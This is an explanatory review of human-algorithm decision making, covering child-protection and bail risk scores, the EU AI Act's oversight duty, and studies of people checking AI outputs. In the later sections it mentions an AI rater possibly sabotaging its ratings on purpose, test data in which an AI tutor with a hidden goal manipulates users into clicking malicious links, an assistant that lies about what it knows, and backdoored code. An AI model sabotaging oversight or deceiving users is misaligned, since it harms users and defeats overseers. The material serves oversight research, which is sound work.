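| **Children in the worst 1% of the harm index** | −60% | 0.004 |

For comparison, children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial had a harm index 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children's. The first two results are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third is stronger, but the researchers had not planned that analysis. The number of re-reports to the agency did not change significantly. The trial therefore gives good but not conclusive evidence that the score reduced harm.

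Workers with the score chose better among the children they could investigate, without investigating more families or more children with high scores. Random assignment makes this measurable, much as it did in Dane County. The two groups of children faced the same danger on average before the decision, so if the children one group of teams left alone later suffer less harm, those teams probably identified endangered children better. The harm index for children left alone was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, though only marginally significant. Investigators also found an injury in about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they didn't.

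A score can help people even if they don't investigate the highest scores more often, because the risk to a child differs from the benefit of acting, as with bail. A high score may describe a family that the agency already knows well. The agency had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score within the previous year, and another visit might have achieved little.

When workers had the score, they more often mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time in their notes, such as whether a concern was new. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, including those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus on what the new allegation meant given that history. But Grimon and Mills can't rule out that the score only reminded workers to consider the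 history, as any number might have.

### Would the child-protection score do better alone?

Grimon and Mills conclude that workers with the score outperformed both the workers alone and the algorithm alone, which would be complementarity. The trial directly compared workers with and without the score, but it couldn't compare workers with the score to the algorithm alone, because the law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score.

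The researchers estimated it by supposing that the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, the same share as in the trial. When the workers' decision matched this rule, the outcome was known. When workers had investigated a child outside the top 30%, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours the algorithm. When workers had not investigated a child in the top 30%, the researchers tried a range of possible benefits from investigating.

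Under what the researchers consider realistic benefits, the children did better when workers used the score than they would have with the algorithm alone. But the difference was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish complementarity. The estimate also relies on an assumption that favours the algorithm, which could well perform worse than estimated.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether workers should have followed the score a little more. Among children with a score of 20 whom workers did not investigate, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers didn't have the tool and only 0.1 above when they did. Forcing workers to investigate every child with a score of 20 might have prevented harm before they had the tool, but with the tool they were already finding most of the children who needed help.

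### How a fair rule leads to unequal decisions

A fairness constraint on a rule limits only the rule's recommendations, so overrides can bring back a gap between groups. In a hypothetical example, judges follow every recommendation to detain but override some recommendations to release.

| People who would not reoffend | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 100 | 100 |
| **Algorithm recommends release** | 80 | 80 |
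| **Judge overrides and detains** | 4 | 20 |
| **Released** | 76 | 60 |

If release is the positive decision, the recommendations satisfy equality of opportunity but the final decisions don't. An earlier study by Albright found a similar pattern in Kentucky, where judges overrode lenient recommendations for moderate-risk defendants more often if the defendant was Black.

People can also respond differently to the same score without openly overriding it. Green and Chen (2019) asked members of the public to predict defendants' risk with an algorithm's help. When the score was higher than a participant's own estimate, it influenced them more if the defendant was Black than if the defendant was white. Auditing the algorithm alone would not reveal this disparity.

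Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) show mathematically that leaving race or other group membership out of a prediction can fail to reduce the gap between groups in final decisions, and can even widen it. Suppose police arrest people in group B more readily, so that two past arrests mean a 35% risk for someone in group A but only 25% for someone in group B. An algorithm that doesn't use group membership would estimate 30% for both. A judge who wrongly believes that group B is more dangerous may then add ten points for the person in group B. An algorithm that used group membership would estimate 25% for that person, and the judge would know that the estimate already accounted for group membership. The law may forbid such an algorithm, but a designer can still test how people respond to different versions before choosing one.

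### When human judgement narrows the gaps

The best tenth of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied made fairer and more accurate decisions than the algorithm. Grimon and Mills also found signs that people and an algorithm can correct each other's unfairness. When teams couldn't see the algorithm's risk score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores, but when they could see it, they investigated both groups at about the same rate.

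Only about 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the size of the change is very uncertain. The gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by an estimated 50% to 80%, but none of these changes was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, which came from a software error.

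The workers, in turn, seem to have limited the algorithm's unfairness. Investigating the children with the highest scores would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did on their own. This could have been fair if those children were in greater danger, but the researchers found no sign that the extra investigations would have reduced harm more.

An agency can't tell from an algorithm's design whether its staff will widen or narrow a gap between groups. It also can't see some of the errors in the final decisions, because the decisions affect which outcomes are observed (the selective labels problem). If the groups are large enough, the agency can still measure how the score changes the errors in each group by randomizing whether staff see it.

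### The objection to relying on human oversight

Many laws and policies let governments use algorithms only if a person supervises them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies. He argues that people often can't do what these policies require, because they follow an algorithm's bad advice, reject its good advice and don't reliably reduce bias. Requiring oversight can then make a faulty algorithm seem safe and let the agency that bought it shift the blame to the staff who use it.

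The judges whose overrides were no better than random are evidence for this objection, because they add little protection against the algorithm's mistakes. A judge who follows a recommendation to avoid blame doesn't provide much oversight either.

Some people do improve on a model's recommendations. The Allegheny screeners resisted wrong scores, and the judge in Dane County demanded less unnecessary bail than if the recommendations had been followed. A person may also be needed for reasons other than average accuracy. The Colorado tool couldn't read the new allegation, so without a person it would have missed a clear report of sexual abuse in a family with no history. A defendant can also tell a judge something that no form covers.

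These replies show that oversight can work, but not that requiring it is enough. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the policy assumes. The Dane County trial was such a test, and its disappointing result gave the county a reason to reconsider the tool. A small agency would find this requirement harder to meet, because it may have too few cases to measure the benefits or the errors.

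### The European Union's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. The Act separately requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

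These rules partly answer Green's objection because they require more than having a person sign off on each decision. But knowing about automation bias doesn't necessarily prevent it, and the duty doesn't require a trial showing that the person and the system make better decisions together.

The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include the oversight duties, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

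The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives two new dates for when the rules will apply. The first, 2 December 2027, is for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and certain systems that assist judges. The second, 2 August 2028, is for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

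One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume that its system complies with the corresponding rules. By October 2026, the only harmonised standard for high-risk systems covered quality management, so providers still had no standard setting out what effective human oversight requires.

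## Combining human and AI judgement to check AI outputs

AI developers have a problem much like the lender's, except that the cases are AI outputs. People rate a model's answers for accuracy, helpfulness and safety, and developers use these ratings to train and test the model. If raters can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, training rewards both. Outputs get harder to rate as they get longer and more complex.

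Developers also use language models as raters, because they are fast and cheap. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether a model can replace human raters on a given task, and find that some models can do so on some tasks. But an AI rater may share the blind spots of the model it checks. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, add that a capable model might deliberately sabotage its ratings, and that developers have to keep asking people what they value because people's values change. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues therefore want to combine human and AI ratings instead of choosing between them.

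### Deferral in fact-checking

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers then trained another Gemini model to check the sentences. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotes, explains whether they support each claim, and gives a verdict.

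To measure the model's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left an average of about 33 per sentence. The final verdict is the majority verdict among these outputs, and the confidence is the share of outputs that give it. If 20 of 33 outputs call a sentence accurate, the verdict is "accurate" with a confidence of 61%.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual members of the public were right on 75.1%, and the majority vote of several people on 80.6%. The researchers deferred the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. This table shows the number of correct verdicts, calculated from the published percentages.

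| | AI alone | Deferral | Deferral, and people see evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1,638 kept by the AI** | 1,513 | 1,513 | 1,513 |
| **280 deferred** | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) | 237 (84.5%) |
| **Total** | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,713 (89.3%) | 1,750 (91.2%) |

Deferring 14.6% of the sentences to people raised overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, because people were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on those sentences. This gain was statistically significant and is an example of complementarity. The paper gives an overall accuracy of 91.3% with evidence, slightly above the figure in the table.

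More than half of the AI's 236 errors were on sentences it kept rather than deferred to people, so no person had a chance to correct them. Deferral was still necessary, because when people rated every sentence with the AI's help, they did better than without it but worse than the AI alone.

The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which can make a gain look too large. The method also beat the AI at a range of other thresholds, so this choice is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

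### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help, each with a different group of people. The most successful was evidence-only assistance, which showed the AI's search results and selected quotes but not its reasoning or verdict. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 deferred sentences. The 45% is an estimate based on the other figures.

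| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Seeing everything helped people most when the AI was right, but it also led them to accept its mistakes. Deferral makes this over-reliance more harmful because it selects the sentences on which the AI is least reliable. The AI's verdicts were wrong on about 12% of all sentences but on almost 40% of the deferred ones.

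Raters could check the quotes, which could be useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that help works when it lets people verify an answer. Showing search results without selected quotes made no clear difference, so the AI's useful contribution seems to have been picking out the relevant passages.

Other changes helped less. In a form of debate, raters saw AI-generated arguments for and against the sentence's accuracy. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than without help, perhaps because they had so much to read. The researchers had not trained the model to generate arguments for both sides, so a version with that training might help more. A bonus for accurate ratings did not reduce over-reliance, though a bonus did in the maze experiments.

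### Why the help stopped working

People became better at the task with practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, individual accuracy without help was 82.7% on all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the deferred sentences it was 74.1%, slightly higher than the 73.3% that raters in the earlier round had achieved with evidence. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

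A likely explanation is that practised raters could find good sources themselves, so the AI's quotes added little, while its wrong verdicts could still mislead them. The raters who came back may also have been the better ones.

Although the evidence clearly helped less experienced raters, it probably accounts for only part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because practice may also have contributed. The 89.3% comes from the first round, but the experiment that produced the 91.3% was open to everyone who had taken part before. In the later round, deferral reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence.

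### A gain of four questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried deferral on a much wider range of tasks, using 1,886 questions from nine datasets that included science exams, logic puzzles, long stories and factual questions. In three datasets, raters read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work and judged whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence, and 420 people answered without the model's help.

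The researchers dropped one dataset on which the model was almost always right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the deferral rules and measured accuracy on the other 952. The model was right on 68.9% of these, the majority vote of people on 49.9%, and the best deferral rules on 69.3%. The gain of 0.4 points over the model alone is about four questions, which could easily be chance. The researchers estimated that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

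People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so deferral achieved only about a twentieth of the possible gain. The model's confidence was often similar whether its answer was right or wrong. On the suspicious-behaviour tasks, a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. None of the 39 ways of calculating or adjusting confidence did noticeably better.

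Better calibration can't solve this, because a model that gives every conversation the same score of 60% can be perfectly calibrated, but a threshold on that score would defer either all of the conversations or none.

The disagreements followed patterns that confidence didn't capture. In one dataset, an AI tutor had a hidden goal, such as getting the user to click a suspicious link or reveal a researcher's email address. People were better at noticing social manipulation, while the model was better at noticing technical threats such as the links. This suggests using a case's content to decide whether to send it to a person.

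### Candidate lists and subtasks

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the questions where the model was least confident. The first, a candidate list, showed the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On 122 test questions, it raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions. The list raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller rise was not statistically significant. Even when the model's main answer was wrong, people chose one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

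The second kind of help was subtask delegation. The model broke each question into about nine smaller ones, and people answered those on which its confidence was below 80%. The model then combined all the answers. This seemed to help with questions that require several separate facts, because people could look up each fact on which the model's confidence was low. On 20 such questions, the majority answer was correct 55% of the time with subtasks and 45% without.

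However, subtask delegation never produced the right final answer on the 17 test questions about suspicious behaviour. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model divided the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, plants and cats, none of which was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Its high confidence in these subtasks was not evidence that it had chosen the right ones.

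### A larger opportunity in safety tasks

Shi and colleagues looked for complementarity in tasks closer to the checks that AI safety requires. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. For some items, people judged whether an AI had lied or whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe instruction. Other items covered facts, culture, bias and reasoning.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone was right on 65.3% of items, and panels of three people were right on 62.5%. The oracle ceiling for combining them was 78.0%, an opportunity of 12.7 percentage points over Sonnet alone. People were a better partner for Sonnet than a second AI model was, although they were less accurate than either model. On the test items, pairing people with either Sonnet or Gemini 3 Flash gave a ceiling of 78% to 79%, compared with 74.9% for pairing the two models.

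This opportunity is probably larger than in everyday rating work. The researchers excluded datasets on which a model already scored 70% or more, since people would have little to correct. On one excluded task, detecting backdoors in computer code, a model was right 95.8% of the time.

### Higher scores but fewer corrections

Shi and colleagues adapted both kinds of help from the previous study. Their candidate lists showed up to three of Sonnet's answers in random order, without its confidence, so that people would be less drawn to its first choice. Gemini provided the subtasks. The table shows the panels' accuracy. The "model right" figures are calculated from the paper's other results.

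| | Model right | Model wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No help, compared with Sonnet** | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| **Candidate list from Sonnet** | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| **No help, compared with Gemini** | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| **Subtasks from Gemini** | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

With subtasks, people's overall accuracy was higher, but they were much less useful as a check on the model. Gemini was wrong on about 36.6% of the items. Without help, people got 36.2% of those right, so they could have corrected Gemini on 0.366 × 0.362, or 13.2%, of all items. With subtasks, that share was 8.0%. A developer who measured only people's overall accuracy would conclude that the subtasks had improved oversight.

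The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Each kind of help was associated with a gain of more than 30 points on questions about bias. But on factual questions that require a web search, panels with candidate lists scored 26.3 points lower than panels without help. The model could not search the web when it wrote those lists, so this result may reflect poor suggestions as well as people's trust in them.

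People rarely used the alternatives on the candidate lists. On questions about lying, when the first-ranked answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. In one item, an AI assistant answered a user as if they were male, then said it had no information about their gender. All three people without help correctly called this deceptive, but two of the three who saw the list chose the other answer, even though "deceptive" was on it.

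People often had little to do in the subtasks. On questions about culture, the model had already answered 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

### Why routing captured so little

The researchers then tried to choose between the human and AI answers automatically. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and source of answers. On average, this was 0.3 points less accurate than always using the better single source. Even this estimate is generous, because for each combination they counted whichever routing rule did best on the test items.

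Some rules did produce small gains. One compared agreement among the three people with agreement among five answers from the model, then chose the more consistent source. When it combined Sonnet with people who had no help, it was right on 67.9% of the 3,163 test items, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 64.6% for people. The gain over Sonnet was statistically significant but only about 7% of what was possible, since the ceiling on these items was 79.1%.

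Many of the errors that the rule failed to correct were ones the model made consistently. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, people correctly said that the robot should refuse, but Sonnet answered all five times that it should go ahead, and the rule kept Sonnet's answer.

Shi and colleagues also tested routing by content. They turned the patterns from the earlier study into written instructions, which a language model used to decide who should answer each question. On average, this did no better than the AI alone. The patterns may have been too specific to the earlier tasks to work well as general routing rules.

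### Limits of the comparison

The evidence that help reduced people's corrections is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial. Shi and colleagues collected ratings with and without help in separate studies, and their records don't show that people were randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so the effect of candidate lists or subtasks can't be separated from the effect of the model used.

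Two data problems nearly changed the results. In one dataset, the group without help had about seven votes per question because older ratings were included, while the other groups had about three. Larger panels tend to be more accurate, so help looked more harmful than it was. In another dataset, a program discarded 25.8% of the ratings from people without help because of their formatting, but almost none from people who used subtasks. This accounted for most of the subtasks' apparent advantage. The researchers corrected both problems, but the second shows that a difference between interfaces can easily be mistaken for a difference in judgement.

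Some of the labels are also questionable. In a set of recordings of AI agents, the label seems to record whether the agent succeeded at a harmful task, not whether it behaved suspiciously. A rater who correctly noticed a failed attempt could therefore be marked wrong.

### Why the three studies disagree

The studies differ most clearly in how well people did on the cases where the AI was unsure. In Jain and colleagues' study, people were right on 71.3% of the deferred sentences and the AI on 60.5%. On the low-confidence test questions in Xu and colleagues' study, the majority vote of people was right on 35.2% and the AI on 37.7%. These questions were hard for both people and the AI, so there was little reason to defer them.

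The task explains some of this, because people can look up a fact, but few can solve an advanced chemistry problem by searching the web. The later studies also found gains on factual questions. In the study by Xu and colleagues, deferral raised accuracy on these from 86.7% to 88.3%, only about three more right answers out of 180. In the study by Shi and colleagues, routing between people and Sonnet raised it from 81.2% to as much as 86.2%. With Gemini, which was already right on 89.2%, the best rule added only 0.4 points.

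Confidence was also more useful in the first study, where Jain and colleagues trained their model for this one task and sampled it 50 times, with a web search in each run. A threshold that works for one task may not work when the cases include puzzles, opinions and deception, because the same confidence can mean different things in each.

The studies disagree less about whether AI assistance helps than their headline results suggest. The candidate lists and most of the subtasks showed people the model's answers, and Jain and colleagues also found that showing verdicts led to over-reliance. Neither later study tested showing evidence without a verdict, so neither contradicts the earlier finding that this helped. We don't know whether it would also help people detect deception, where it is less clear what evidence to show. A quote can show whether a date is correct, but a suspicious transfer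 in an agent's records may look ordinary unless the rater also sees what the user asked for.

More capable models may leave people fewer errors to correct, as in the fact-checking calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol. All three studies used models well behind the best available in late 2026, so the gains they found are a poor guide to how much people would improve on a current model.

### Newer results and other ways to use ratings

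Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's, which had reduced over-reliance in the experiment with pictures of meals. Judging first did not improve performance in a newer medical trial, described in *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026). In that trial, 48 doctors classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 0%. The doctors' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. In the final stage, doctors who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The trial tested only one skill, and the AI failed unusually suddenly, so it doesn't rule out that judging first could help people rate AI outputs.

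Raters may also lose skill over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that prolonged use of AI systems weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. They want developers to design systems that support critical judgement and keep those abilities in use. The raters in the fact-checking study improved with practice, but the study didn't follow people who had depended on an AI for months or years.

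Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having an AI rate every output and people rate a sample when developers only need to know how often a model's outputs are safe, not which individual ratings are wrong. In a simple version of this idea, an AI might rate 80% of 10,000 outputs as safe. If people check a random 500 and find that the AI's figure is 5 points too high for that sample, the developer can lower the estimate for all 10,000 to about 75%. Kim's method also calculates how many human ratings a study needs, and assigns more of them to the types of output where the AI's ratings are poor predictors of people's ratings.

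This avoids the routing problem because the random sample includes some of the AI's confident errors. However, it corrects the average rating but not the individual ratings, so a developer who wants to block each unsafe output or train a model on each rating still has to find the cases where the AI is wrong.
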